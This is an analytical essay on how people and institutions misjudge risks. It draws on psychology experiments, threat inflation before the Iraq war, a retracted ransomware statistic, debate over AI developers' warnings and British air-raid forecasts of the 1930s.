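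Suppose a hospital manager gives "a cyberattack will close us this year" a support of 1 and "no attack will close us" a support of 9. The judged probability of closure is then 10 per cent. A consultant divides the attack into a stolen password, a software flaw and a corrupt supplier, and the manager gives each a support of 0.7. Total support for closure rises to 2.1 and its judged probability rises to 19 per cent, although the manager has learned nothing about the hospital.

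Raising an estimate can make it more accurate. More than nine in ten American deaths were from natural causes, so unpacking brought the students' estimates closer to the truth. Unpacking can also lower an estimate. In a 2004 study, Steven Sloman and colleagues found that people judged a category less likely when the examples listed were unusual.

The political psychologist Philip Tetlock found that unpacking affected experts too. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he describes asking specialists to imagine in detail how a country such as Canada might break up or stay together. Afterwards, the probabilities they gave to mutually exclusive futures added up to more than 100 per cent. The experts most willing to consider different points of view, who usually forecast better than their colleagues, inflated their estimates the most.

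### Strong feelings about a danger

People also respond to how a danger feels. In the late 1970s Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked people to rate technologies and activities on scales such as how much dread they caused and how well science understood them. The ratings formed two clusters, one for dangers that seem catastrophic, fatal and beyond people's control, which Slovic called dread, and another for dangers that are new, invisible and poorly understood. People saw hazards as riskier especially when they scored high on dread. In one set of 30 hazards, students and members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, ranked nuclear power as the most dangerous, while experts ranked it twentieth.

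These are correlations, and people may dread a technology because they already think it dangerous. Some experimental evidence suggests that general feelings about a technology affect judgements of its risk. Melissa Finucane and colleagues found in 2000 that people who learned a technology had large benefits judged its risks to be lower, and people who learned it had high risks judged its benefits to be lower. Efendic (2021), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the work in two larger studies and again found a strong negative relationship between judged risk and benefit across three technologies.

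Strong feelings may also make people pay less attention to probability. Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, asked 40 people to choose between $50 and a kiss from their favourite film star. The kiss was chosen by 35 per cent of people when the prize was certain, and by 70 per cent when they had only a 1 per cent chance of getting it. The researchers concluded that emotional outcomes keep much of their appeal even when very unlikely. Klein and colleagues (2018), in *Many Labs 2*, repeated the experiment with 7,218 people and found a small difference in the opposite direction, with 51 per cent choosing the kiss when the prize was certain and 47 per cent when it was unlikely. FORRT's online atlas of replications lists no other attempt in its entry *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*.

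The legal scholar Cass Sunstein cited the 2001 experiment as evidence for "probability neglect". *Probability Neglect* (Sunstein 2002) argues that people with strong emotions focus on how bad an outcome would be and largely ignore how likely it is. The failed replication used a pleasant outcome, so it does not directly refute his claim about fear. Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2011) report two experiments of their own in *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks*. People would pay the same amount to remove a vividly described cancer risk from drinking water even when the risk was ten times greater. People also demanded the same payment to accept a painful electric shock whether the chance of receiving it was 1 per cent or 100 per cent.

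According to Sunstein, people often respond to large differences in probability, and they give it more weight when they can see what a precaution costs. Probability neglect can also affect spending without distorting the estimate. A planner could correctly put the chance of an attack at 3 per cent and still spend as if the attack were nearly certain. Kahan, Slovic and colleagues objected in *Fear of Democracy* (2006) that Sunstein treated too many disagreements about risk as mistakes, when some reflect different ideas about how society should be run.

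A new AI capability has many of the features in these experiments. Developers often announce it with a striking demonstration, which people can easily turn into a story about a terrorist or a criminal gang. The technology is new and its workings are obscure, and the people at risk cannot control it. How much people dread it depends on its use. Help with making a pathogen is more frightening than help with finding software flaws, even if criminals are more likely to exploit the flaws. Many people also use chatbots every day, and that familiarity should make AI in general less frightening. All this is an inference from studies of other hazards. It is a reason to check an alarming estimate, but not to think the estimate is wrong.

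### How one person's error becomes public belief

*Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) explains how a belief can spread until most people hold it, whether or not it is true. Suppose a company announces that its AI model has found a serious flaw in banking software. The announcement gives everyone a memorable example, and campaigners, companies or officials who want action keep drawing attention to it, for selfish reasons, good ones or both. People who know little about software reasonably take other people's worry as evidence, which Kuran and Sunstein call an informational cascade. Some who have doubts keep quiet or say they agree because they do not want to look careless, which is a reputational cascade. As people hear more warnings and fewer objections, the danger comes to mind more easily and seems more likely, so more of them repeat the warning. Eventually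 the government comes under pressure to act.

An informational cascade can start from very little evidence. Suppose the security chiefs of a hundred banks take turns saying whether a threat is serious. Each has private evidence that points the right way two times in three, gives it the same weight as each earlier opinion, and trusts it in a tie. If the first two call the threat serious, the third will agree even if their own evidence suggests otherwise, because it is two against one, and so will everyone after that. If the threat is minor, there is a one in nine chance that the first two both have misleading evidence. A planner would then hear a hundred matching opinions that contain no more information than the first two.

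By the same calculation, if the threat is serious, there is a one in nine chance that the first two opinions will reassure everyone else. But alarm spreads more easily than reassurance, because a dramatic event is easier to talk about than an attack that did not happen. Kuran and Sunstein add that people with good information of their own may not be swayed, and that campaigns of this kind often do good by drawing attention to neglected problems.

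Their main examples of costly errors include the alarms over chemical waste at Love Canal in New York State and over Alar, a chemical used on apples. Cases chosen because the alarm was costly cannot show how often cascades exaggerate danger. In two of Pachur's three studies, heavy media coverage of dramatic deaths did not raise people's estimates, which is another reason for caution. Cascades may have more effect on which dangers a government acts on than on people's estimates. In *Precautions against What*, Sunstein (2005) argues that ease of recall and cascades help to explain why different countries take precautions against different risks.

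### Why people also underestimate new threats

People are bad at estimating quantities that grow faster and faster. Tversky and Kahneman gave people five seconds to estimate 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 × 7 × 8. The median answer was 512, and it was 2,250 in another group that saw the numbers in descending order. The correct answer is 40,320. People seem to have multiplied the first few numbers and guessed the rest from there, which gives too low an answer because the later steps add far more than the early ones.

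Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria also found that people underestimate exponential growth, in which a quantity multiplies by the same factor in each period. In their 1975 experiments, people saw the start of a series and estimated a later value. In many cases, two-thirds of the answers were less than a tenth of the correct value. Explaining exponential growth did not improve the estimates, and neither did experience working with it.

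Suppose the number of software flaws an AI model can find doubles every four months. A defender who sees it rise from 100 to 200 and expects another 100 every four months will predict 700 two years after the first count. If the doubling continues, the number will be 6,400. But the doubling may not continue, and a defender who assumes that it must can overestimate the number. The only way to tell whether AI forecasters underestimate growth in practice is to check their past forecasts.

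People also tend to expect the future to resemble their own experience. In a 1962 study quoted by Tversky and Kahneman, the geographer Robert Kates found that people who managed land on flood plains were "very much prisoners of their experience" and treated the largest recent flood as the worst they needed to worry about. Sunstein notes that more people buy earthquake insurance after an earthquake and that the number then falls steadily as memories fade. The availability heuristic explains both the rise and the fall, so it can make people underestimate a danger as well as overestimate it.

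If a disaster has a 1 per cent chance of happening each year, a manager has an 82 per cent chance of working for twenty years without seeing it. In 2004 Ralph Hertwig and colleagues compared people who read the probabilities of a gamble with people who learned them by trying it repeatedly. Those who learned from experience chose as if rare outcomes were less likely than they were. People who read a scenario about a rare attack may therefore overestimate its likelihood, while engineers who have run a network for years without such an attack may underestimate it.

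Defenders may also underestimate their opponents. Tversky and Kahneman hypothesized that people in a conflict find their own plans easier to think about than their opponent's, and so expect the opponent to show less initiative and imagination. They called this the "fallacy of initiative." If they were right, defenders will be slow to see how attackers might use a new tool in ways nobody has demonstrated.

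### Which errors matter for trained analysts

These experiments don't show whether the errors that raise estimates outweigh those that lower them in a particular case. Timing probably matters, since the insurance figures suggest that people are most likely to overestimate a danger just after a dramatic event and to underestimate it after a long quiet period. The same analyst may also make both errors at once, giving too much weight to an attack in the news and too little to how much the technology will improve over the next three years.

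It is also unclear how far the results apply to professionals. Paying people for correct answers did not remove the errors in Tversky and Kahneman's 1973 experiments, and the average estimates from the professionals in Istanbul were inconsistent, as students' were on similar questions. But unlike intelligence analysts, most participants in these studies had only seconds or minutes to answer, no colleagues to challenge them and no stake in the answer.

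The best evidence on analysts' actual work comes from a 2014 paper in which David Mandel and Alan Barnes checked 1,514 forecasts from Canadian strategic intelligence reports against what happened. The analysts were very good at telling which events would happen, and senior analysts were better than junior ones. Their main fault was underconfidence. Events they called likely happened more often than their probabilities implied, and events they called unlikely happened less often. They were more underconfident on harder questions and on those that mattered more for policy.

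Underconfidence means that the analysts' estimates for unlikely events were somewhat too high. The error is much smaller than the one in the missile forecasts of the 1950s, and it does not suggest that these analysts were prone to alarm, since their estimates for likely events were too low. Most of the forecasts concerned politics and conflict in regions the analysts knew well, where they could compare each case with many earlier ones. Analysts assessing a new technology have few earlier cases for comparison.

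## Who gains from a high estimate

In politics and business, a high estimate of a danger can bring someone votes, money or attention. Political scientists call it threat inflation when someone presents a danger as greater than a disinterested reading of the evidence would support. Thrall and Cramer, who edited a book of research on the subject, limit the term to efforts by elites, meaning officials, politicians and others with influence over public debate.

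### The case for war in Iraq

Many political scientists expect democracies to catch exaggerated threats, because voters suffer the consequences of unnecessary wars, and the press, independent experts and opposition parties can challenge a government's evidence. This "marketplace of ideas" worked poorly before the American invasion of Iraq in March 2003, and Kaufmann (2004) tried to explain why in *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas*. President George W. Bush's administration had claimed, almost entirely wrongly, that the Iraqi leader, Saddam Hussein, possessed chemical and biological weapons, would soon have nuclear ones, was working with al-Qaeda and could not be deterred.

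Kaufmann gives four signs that separate threat inflation from ordinary caution:

1. The claims go beyond anything disinterested experts would find plausible.
2. They assume the worst on many questions that have little to do with each other.
3. They apply a lower standard of proof to alarming evidence than to reassuring evidence.
4. They are circular, as when officials inferred Hussein's weapons from his hostile intentions and his intentions from his weapons.

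The second sign is useful because honest errors on unrelated questions should partly cancel out. If each of five estimates is equally likely to be too high or too low, all five will be too high only about 3 per cent of the time. However, a mistaken assumption shared by all the estimates can also make them all too high, even if nobody wants to exaggerate.

The administration's main evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme was the country's attempt to import aluminium tubes. Officials said the tubes were suitable only for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Independent experts and the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites for the United Nations, pointed out that Iraq had stopped using that alloy in centrifuges before 1991. The tubes' coating suited rockets, and Iraq had ordered 120,000, far more than it would have needed for enrichment.

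Kaufmann's first explanation for why such objections had so little effect is that the administration changed the question. Until 2002, the debate was about stopping Iraq from attacking its neighbours, and most experts thought the United States could do that without a war. Suppose that 60 voters in 100 agree with them and 40 want to invade. Officials then persuade everyone that the most important question is whether Hussein might attack an American city, and half of the 60 would rather invade than run that risk. Voters now favour war by 70 to 30, although nobody has changed their mind about whether protecting Iraq's neighbours requires one.

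The White House also controlled which intelligence became public, and people trusted the president more than his critics on foreign policy. The press and the opposition did little to correct him. More than 30 senators and 100 representatives attended hearings between July and October 2002, and according to Kaufmann none of them questioned the nuclear claims. Finally, the attacks of 11 September 2001 had made the public less sceptical. Kaufmann accepts that a single case cannot predict the future. But he considers the first four causes part of the structure of American politics, so he thinks nobody should be confident that similar failures won't recur.

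The polls he cites only partly support his argument. Support for an invasion was 74 per cent in November 2001, fell to about 50 per cent by August 2002, when the public campaign began, and rose to 66 per cent in March 2003. The campaign may well have created a majority for war, but about half the public already favoured invasion.

Kaufmann also says that the errors did not come from the intelligence agencies, and lists CIA analysts among those who doubted the centrifuge theory. But the Senate Intelligence Committee reported in July 2004 that the CIA had championed that theory against the Energy Department's experts, and that most of the main judgements in the agencies' October 2002 estimate were overstated or unsupported. Analysts were therefore responsible for some of the exaggeration, as they were for the missile gap. However, the agencies had judged that Hussein was unlikely to attack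 the United States unprovoked, and the administration argued the opposite.

In Kaufmann's view, a long-lasting public reluctance to fight further wars would count in favour of the marketplace of ideas. American public opinion did turn strongly against war after Iraq and Afghanistan, according to a chapter by Benjamin Friedman published by the Cato Institute, a US think tank that favours lower military spending, but this correction came too late to prevent the invasion of Iraq.

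### Four explanations

Thrall and Cramer's book compares four explanations of threat inflation. The table gives each in outline.

| Explanation | Where the high estimate comes from | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realism | States cannot be sure of their rivals' power or intentions, so they assume the worst | Estimates follow the rival's strength and fall as information improves | Estimates that stay high after a thorough search finds nothing |
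| Domestic politics | Leaders, agencies and companies gain from alarm | Claims change when the speaker's interests change | Groups that often raise alarms against their own interests |
| Psychology | People misjudge vivid or unfamiliar dangers | Officials believe in private what they say in public | Private records that are much more doubtful than the speeches |
| Constructivism | Shared ideas about who is an enemy decide what looks threatening | The same weapon causes alarm in one country's hands and not in another's | Reactions that depend only on what the weapon can do |

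Realism is a poor explanation for the high estimate of Iraq's nuclear programme. Inspectors worked there almost unhindered from December 2002 to March 2003 and found no sign that the programme had resumed, yet the Bush administration did not lower its estimate. It is harder to tell whether politics or psychology explains the estimate better. Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defence secretary, said in May 2003 that officials had settled on weapons of mass destruction as the reason for war because everyone could agree on it. Kaufmann treats this as close to a confession, but officials could have chosen the argument for its appeal and still believed it.

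*Selling the Market Short?* (Krebs and Kaufmann, 2005) offered competing explanations of the Iraq debate. In 2007, Ronald Krebs and Jennifer Lobasz developed a constructivist explanation. They argued that Bush had established the "war on terror" as the accepted meaning of the September 11 attacks, which left leading Democrats without an acceptable way to oppose a war presented as part of it.

### Concentrated benefits and thinly spread costs

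Friedman, combining realism with domestic politics, argues that the United States is so safe and rich that foreign policy mistakes rarely hurt most of its citizens, so few people have a reason to check what officials tell them. Suppose a new weapon costs $1 billion and 100 million households pay for it equally. Each pays $10, which is too little to justify spending an evening studying the weapon. Ten contractors who receive $100 million each can afford to fund studies and lobby Congress. The public then hears mostly from people who benefit from the weapon. They can mislead the public without lying, by describing a terrible possibility accurately and leaving out how unlikely it is.

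The same reasoning predicts a weak response to a threat when a few groups would bear the costs and everyone else would benefit a little. When some groups stand to gain a lot and others to lose a lot, they argue in public and the response is more balanced. Friedman also expects agencies to promote the threats that suit their existing work. The US Coast Guard, for example, might hesitate to emphasise the threat of terrorism if fighting it would take ships away from harbour patrols. He therefore thinks governments exaggerate old dangers and respond slowly to new ones.

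Friedman accepts that these interests often conflict. Agencies that compete for money may criticise each other's warnings, as the Army and Navy did with the Air Force's missile forecasts, and a president who wants to cut the military budget or end a war has a reason to play dangers down. But almost any statement serves somebody's interest, so the theory can explain every estimate after the fact. Testing it would require identifying the interests first and then checking whether the estimates follow them. If agencies frequently issued warnings that would lose them money or missions, that would be strong evidence against the theory.

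Under this theory, one would expect companies that sell protection against AI-driven attacks to exaggerate the danger, because they gain a lot from alarm while each customer pays a little more. One would also expect lawmakers to give the same danger too little attention, because strict regulation of AI developers would put heavy costs on a few rich companies and bring a small benefit to everyone else.

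### The ransomware figure

*Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, April 2025) reported that AI was behind about 80 per cent of ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. Two of the four authors worked at the MIT Sloan School of Management and two at Safe Security, which sells cybersecurity products. The paper urged executives to act at once and adopt AI in their own defences.

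The paper reached its figure by counting every attack by groups it labelled "AI-enabled", without examining the attacks themselves. Eight such groups carried out 2,272 of the 2,811 incidents it covered from 2023 and 2024. For four of the groups, which carried out 1,707 of the attacks, it cited advisories from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. Gooding (2025), in *Security Community Slams MIT-Linked Report Claiming AI Powers 80% of Ransomware*, noted that none of the cited advisories mentions AI. Without those four groups, the share of incidents counted as AI-enabled falls from 81 to 20 per cent.

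Even 20 per cent is more than the evidence supports. For Akira, the largest remaining group, the paper cited an article warning that the group was "poised to" launch AI-driven attacks in 2025, after the period studied. Of the eight sources, only the one for Funksec has a title claiming that the group already used AI, and Funksec accounted for 74 attacks, less than 3 per cent of the total. The paper also described WannaCry and NotPetya as AI-powered, although both were conventional self-spreading programs from 2017.

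Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan's *Newsletter #59* (2025) promoted the 80 per cent figure to the research group's members. In September, Sivesind wrote on a security news site, in *When Ransomware Meets AI* (2025), that the statistic was based on "comprehensive, real-world data". The security researcher Kevin Beaumont, who tracks many of the ransomware groups, then called the findings "almost complete nonsense", according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025). Another researcher, Marcus Hutchins, said the method made him laugh even harder than the title.

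MIT Sloan withdrew the paper and said it was working on an update. Michael Siegel, the lead author, replied that the paper's main points were that criminals were using AI more, that someone should find a way to measure this, and that companies could prepare. These are reasonable points, but the paper's summary had stated without qualification that AI "drives 80% of the ransomware attacks".

Safe Security stood to gain from the figure, which fits Friedman's theory. It is less clear what the MIT researchers stood to gain, and careless counting would explain the result just as well. Open debate did correct this claim after about six months. Beaumont and Hutchins already followed ransomware groups for their own work, and anyone could read the footnotes. Much of the evidence about Iraq, by contrast, was secret.

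### Merging separate incidents

A writer can also create alarm without using a false number. *The Rhetoric of AI Panic* (Lawson, 2026) examined a post that the AI critic Gary Marcus published in October 2026 under the headline "Breaking news: U.S. banks are taking hits from AI agents". The post listed AI agents entering bank accounts, cyberattacks in Japan that the government thought might involve Chinese models, a Latin American "cybercartel", deepfakes and disinformation, and an attack on refrigeration systems in France. Marcus concluded that the "perfect storm" he had predicted in cybersecurity had arrived, and that regulation should cover more than frontier models.

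Lawson, who has long studied exaggerated talk about cyberattacks, finds four tactics in the post and in similar coverage:

- **Conflation** treats different dangers as one large danger, which also makes it harder to choose a response.
- **Strategic ambiguity** leaves the audience to fill in the worst. Marcus wrote that the French attack "may have been facilitated by agents", which nobody could disprove.
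- **Appropriation** uses the fear caused by one event to warn about another. Experts told Politico that the attackers in France had probably used traditional methods on equipment needlessly exposed to the internet. The page Marcus linked to did not mention AI agents.
- **Determinism** presents a possible future as certain.

Lawson's list describes how a warning persuades people, not whether it is wrong. "May have" is the right wording when the evidence is incomplete, and several incidents can have a common cause. The important question is how much each case adds. Suppose there are five incidents, each with an independent 20 per cent chance of involving AI agents. The chance that at least one did is 67 per cent, but the expected number is only one, and the chance that all five did is about 1 in 3,000. A reader who counts all five as AI attacks overestimates the expected number fivefold.

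### Warnings from AI developers

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a piece of text for several paragraphs. OpenAI published only a small version at first, saying that people might use the full model to produce fake news, spam or abuse. Some researchers accused it of hype. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. By then, two Brown University graduates had published their own copy.

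In November 2019, OpenAI reported finding no strong evidence of misuse so far. Outside researchers had shown that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. But readers in a Cornell University survey gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the version already public, so holding back the last version had prevented little. OpenAI had warned only that misuse was possible, and a few months without strong evidence of misuse are weak evidence about the long term. It also had no product to sell when it issued the warning, although it set up a company to attract investors a month later.

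The accusation returned in April 2026, when Anthropic gave Claude Mythos to selected business partners but withheld it from the public because it could find and exploit software flaws. A New York Times column called the decision a "terrifying warning sign". In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport quoted the commentator Mo Bitar, who compared Anthropic's releases to Apple's yearly iPhone launches, except that "the product is existential dread". Newport argued that people should almost entirely discount AI companies' claims until someone independent has verified them.

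The linguist Emily Bender thinks warnings about future dangers draw attention away from the AI industry's damage to the environment and its treatment of workers, according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* adds that enthusiasts and doomsayers both end up advertising how powerful the technology is.

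One reply is that a company loses sales when it delays or withholds a model, and few businesses attract customers by calling their product dangerous. It is unclear how much Anthropic lost, because its partners had access to the model. Some critics also suspected that the model was not ready for general release anyway, or that the announcement was meant to impress investors. Commercial motives also don't explain why people who leave the industry warn about AI. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel prize-winning computer scientist, resigned from Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers.

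Outsiders can check some claims about what a model can do. If a company says that its model found a flaw in a web browser, the browser's developers can see whether the flaw is real, and testers with access to the model can repeat the work. But while the model is private, the company decides who tests it. Withholding the model costs the company money, which makes its warning more believable, but it also makes the warning harder to check.

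A warning about AI is more suspect when the person giving it makes an exception for their own system. New Humanist's *He who fights monsters... and AI* describes AI leaders who seem confident that their own superintelligent system would save humanity and a rival's would destroy it. Elon Musk warned in 2016 that Google DeepMind might create an AI dictatorship, and now says that people can trust his own company, xAI, to develop a superintelligent system.

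### Who gains from a low estimate

When a developer wants to sell a model widely, it gains if regulators think the model is harmless. Investors have a similar interest. Peter Thiel, who has invested in OpenAI and other AI companies, was among the first to warn that fear could lead to harmful overregulation. New Humanist notes his motive but still considers the argument, because frightened governments have often taken powers they did not need.

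Businesses that compete with a developer may also want its claims to look exaggerated. AISLE, a security company, reported that cheap open-weight models could recover much of what Mythos had found. AISLE sells its own system for finding software flaws, so it benefits if customers think they do not need Mythos. The chief executive of Hugging Face, which distributes open-weight models, publicised the result in a post. Newport cited the post and AISLE's experiment as separate findings. A reader commented that they were the same finding, and that AISLE had given the models only the relevant piece of code, often with hints. The reader was quoting AISLE's own report, in which the company disclosed this limitation against its own interest.

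Commentators gain readers by exposing hype as well as by raising alarms, and the same person can do both. In April, Marcus published a collection of sceptical responses to Mythos, which Newport's essay partly relied on. Marcus's post about the banks came six months later.

### Why a motive does not settle the question

Suppose a defender thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a new model is dangerous, and then the developer issues a warning. How much the warning should change the estimate depends on how often the developer would warn about a harmless model. In the table, the developer warns about 90 per cent of dangerous models in every case.

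| Share of harmless models it warns about | Chance that the model is dangerous, after a warning |
|---|---|
| 10% | 69% |
| 60% | 27% |
| 90% | 20% |

If a developer has a strong motive to exaggerate, its warning may be worthless as evidence, in which case the estimate stays at 20 per cent. The estimate would fall below that only if the developer were more likely to warn about harmless models than dangerous ones. Reassurance from a company that wants to avoid regulation may also be worthless as evidence, but that is no reason to think the model is more dangerous.

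A motive to give a high estimate is therefore a reason to look for evidence that does not depend on the speaker. In the ransomware case, that evidence was in the paper's footnotes. They did not adequately support the 80 per cent figure, and that would be true even if nobody from Safe Security had worked on the paper.

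## What an overestimate does to defences

### Money moved from one threat to another

An overestimate starts to do harm when somebody spends money because of it. Suppose a hospital has £10 million to divide between defences against ransomware and flooding, and the two threats would do equal damage if it spent nothing. Each million spent on a threat removes about a quarter of the remaining loss from that threat, so spending £x million multiplies the loss by e^(−0.3x).

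With £5 million spent on each threat, the total loss is 2 × e^(−1.5), or about 0.45, where 1 is the full damage from one threat. This is the smallest loss possible, because moving money from one threat to the other would increase the loss from the first by more than it reduced the loss from the second.

Now suppose the managers believe ransomware is five times as damaging as it really is. They choose x, the spending on ransomware, to make 5e^(−0.3x) + e^(−0.3(10 − x)) as small as possible. They therefore move money until one more pound would prevent the same supposed loss on either side:

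1. 5e^(−0.3x) = e^(−0.3(10 − x))
2. Taking logarithms, ln 5 = 0.6x − 3
3. x = (3 + 1.61) / 0.6 = 7.7

Ransomware defences get £7.7 million and flood defences £2.3 million. The real loss is now 0.10 from ransomware plus 0.50 from flooding, a total of 0.60, which is 34 per cent more than with the even split. The hospital is safer from ransomware but more than twice as exposed to flooding.

| How many times too large the managers judge one threat | Split of the £10 million | Extra real loss |
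|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.2 and 3.8 | 6% |
| 5 | 7.7 and 2.3 | 34% |
| 10 | 8.8 and 1.2 | 74% |
| 20 | 10 and almost nothing | 135% |

Small errors do little harm in this model, but large ones do a lot. Underestimating ransomware fivefold would do exactly as much harm as overestimating it fivefold, because it would leave the defence against ransomware underfunded instead of the defence against the other threat. If the managers overestimated both threats fivefold, they would still split the budget correctly, and their only mistake would be asking for too much money. The model also assumes that no defence works against both threats. Offline backups do, so a hospital that buys them loses less when it misjudges which threat is bigger.

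British preparations for air raids in the 1930s shifted attention between threats in this way. *The Expected Attack*, a chapter of Richard Titmuss's official history *Problems of Social Policy* (1950), describes an early emphasis on poison gas. Five of the eight handbooks that the Air Raid Precautions Department issued in 1935 and 1936 dealt with gas, and by the end of 1937 factories had made 19.5 million filter containers for gas masks. Officials knew little about the effects of explosive and incendiary bombs, mainly because the government would not pay for the research. Germany never used gas against British cities, and explosives and fire did the damage. But the Germans probably knew how well Britain had prepared for gas, so the masks may have helped deter its use.

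Armed forces can make the same mistake about their own new weapons. In *DoD's AI Balancing Act*, Panter warns that if the US military believes everything AI vendors promise, it may spend money on the wrong things, grow overconfident and build new weaknesses into its forces. He sees an equal risk in underestimating AI and falling behind an opponent who adopts it sooner.

### British forecasts of air raids

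Britain based its estimate of deaths from bombing on the German raids on London in 1917 and 1918. The Air Staff, the planners of the Royal Air Force, calculated that sixteen night raids had killed or injured 52 people per ton of bombs. In 1924 they rounded this to 50 and assumed that a third of the casualties would die. Other departments multiplied 50 by the tonnage the Air Staff expected Germany to drop, and by 1937 most senior civil officials no longer knew where the figure came from.

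*The Expected Consequences*, the next chapter of Titmuss's history, shows how weak the basis was for the Air Staff's estimate of casualties per ton of bombs. More than 40 per cent of the casualties came from two raids. British anti-aircraft shells caused 130 of the 1,088 casualties, and a rush into a shelter caused another 28. A later official history also put the weight of bombs at about 24.5 tons, rather than the 21 the Air Staff had used. Using the higher tonnage and leaving out those 158 casualties lowers the figure to about 38 casualties per ton.

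The Air Raid Precautions Department raised the estimate to 72 casualties a ton after aircraft dropped 42 tons on Barcelona in March 1938 and reportedly caused 3,000 casualties. In about mid-1939 the Home Office received figures for almost all of the bombing of Barcelona, which averaged 17.2 casualties a ton. Titmuss could not tell from the files whether the other ministries ever saw these figures.

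The expected weight of attack also rose. In 1924 the Air Staff estimated that 100 tons of bombs would fall on London on the first day. By 1937 it expected 644 tons a day and allowed for 3,500 on the first day. That year a government committee assumed sixty days of bombing, with 600,000 people killed and 1.2 million injured. Officials planned mass burials because coffins would have needed 20 million square feet of timber a month. In April 1939 the Ministry of Health sent local authorities a million burial forms.

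In October 1938 eighteen psychiatrists told the ministry that mental casualties might outnumber physical ones by three to one. On the government's figures, that meant 3 to 4 million cases of panic, hysteria and other conditions within six months. Officials also feared a stampede out of London, and in 1931 a committee had suggested that police cordon off the city. In thousands of official papers, Titmuss found hardly any evidence to support these fears. In May 1939 a professor of psychiatry from Barcelona reported no marked increase in acute mental illness there.

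The table compares the forecasts with the wartime figures in *Arithmetic of Stress*, a later chapter of the same history.

| Subject | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 600,000 in sixty days | about 60,000 in the whole war |
| Casualties per ton in large cities | 50, later 72 | 15 to 20 |
| Bombs on London | nearly 10,000 tons in the first fortnight | less than that from piloted aircraft in the whole war |
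| Houses destroyed | at least 500,000 in the first year | 222,000 in the whole war |
| Houses damaged | 1 to 2 million in the first year | about 3.5 million in the whole war |

The committee's forecast of 1.8 million dead and injured, at 50 casualties a ton, implies 36,000 tons of bombs. Germany dropped about 71,000 tons on the United Kingdom, nearly twice as much, but killed a tenth as many people as forecast. The planners wrongly expected the bombs to fall within two months and each ton to cause about three times as many casualties as it did.

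Shelters and evacuation saved lives, which explains some of that difference, and Germany did not attack London in strength until September 1940, a year after war began. But Titmuss thought the gap was far too wide to be explained by technical reasons alone. The full Barcelona figures, available before the war, were close to what British cities experienced. The ratio of 50 was perhaps excusable in 1924, but by the summer of 1939 the government already had evidence that the ratio of 72 was too high.

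The forecasts of mass death also distracted planners from homelessness. On average, a ton of explosive in a built-up area damaged or destroyed 115 houses and drove about 115 people out of their homes, some of them permanently. By June 1941, about 2.25 million people had lost their homes, at least temporarily. Thirty-five people were bombed out for every civilian killed, and the scale surprised the authorities. Dividing every official forecast by ten would have corrected the estimate of deaths but left planners even less prepared for homelessness.

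The expected breakdown in morale did not come either. According to *Argument of Strain*, hospitals and clinics saw fewer patients with neurotic illnesses during the raids, suicides fell, and convictions for drunkenness dropped by more than half. Greater London's civilian population fell by about 17 per cent in the months around the outbreak of war, but by only 12 per cent in the year that included the heaviest bombing.

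Later historians have questioned how complete those records are. Croft (2016), in a doctoral thesis on civilian mental health, argued that government policy helped create the story of a war with few psychological casualties. According to The Psychologist, the social researcher Tom Harrisson claimed in 1941 that traumatised people were staying in bed because they were ashamed to see a doctor. Jones, Woolven and colleagues, in *Civilian Morale During the Second World War*, found little evidence that admissions for mental illness had increased, but left open whether stress-related stomach and heart complaints had. Hidden illness of this kind could make Titmuss's account too optimistic, but it could hardly conceal millions of cases of panic.

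The forecasts probably influenced diplomacy too. Winston Churchill later wrote that ministers had to imagine "the most frightful scenes of ruin and slaughter in London" if they quarrelled with Hitler. In September 1938, days before the Munich agreement gave Germany part of Czechoslovakia, Prime Minister Neville Chamberlain told his cabinet that while flying home over London he had pictured a German bomber on the same course. A German air force study that month concluded that Germany lacked the means to defeat Britain from the air. It is hard to say how much the fear of bombing mattered, because Chamberlain also had a small army, a public that dreaded another war and Commonwealth governments that did not want to fight over Czechoslovakia.

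### Harm from the precaution

The air-raid forecasts harmed people before any bombs fell. The forecast of 50 casualties per ton of bombs implied a need for 1 to 2.8 million hospital beds, depending on how long patients stayed. In 1938 the Ministry of Health's new hospital division rejected this as impossible and privately doubted the Air Ministry's estimates, according to *Preparations*. It did not share its doubts with other departments or feel competent to argue with the Air Ministry. In February 1939 the minister told Parliament of plans to find about 200,000 beds in existing hospitals (Hansard 1939).

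To free those beds, hospitals sent home some 140,000 patients in about two days in September 1939, 40,000 more than the ministry had intended. *Hospitals in Transition* describes people with operable cancer going home untreated and patients with infectious tuberculosis returning to crowded houses with young children. A hospital social worker called it "untold suffering on itself as precaution against potential suffering". Air raids over the entire war put about 40 per cent fewer civilians in hospital than hospitals had sent home in those two days.

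The beds were also hard to give back. The government was paying £100,000 a week for empty beds in London's voluntary hospitals, some of which were in debt, and many governing bodies opposed taking in more sick people. Still, by May 1940 the ministry had released over 1,000 institutions with about 85,000 beds.

The scheme did some good. It treated 82,000 sick soldiers in its first eight months, and the planning gave hospitals operating equipment, laboratories and specialist centres they had lacked. *Hospitals for War Victims* adds that the number of beds never became a really serious problem. But these benefits came mostly from building and equipping hospitals, which the government could have done without emptying the wards on the first day of war.

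An American vaccination campaign ran into a similar difficulty in 2003. Smallpox killed about three in ten of those who caught it, and doctors had eradicated it by 1980. After the anthrax letters of 2001, the US government feared that an enemy might have kept the virus. In October 2002, US intelligence agencies judged that there was an even chance that smallpox was part of an Iraqi weapons programme. In December, President Bush announced a plan to vaccinate about 500,000 health workers who would respond to an outbreak, and then up to 10 million other health workers, police and firefighters.

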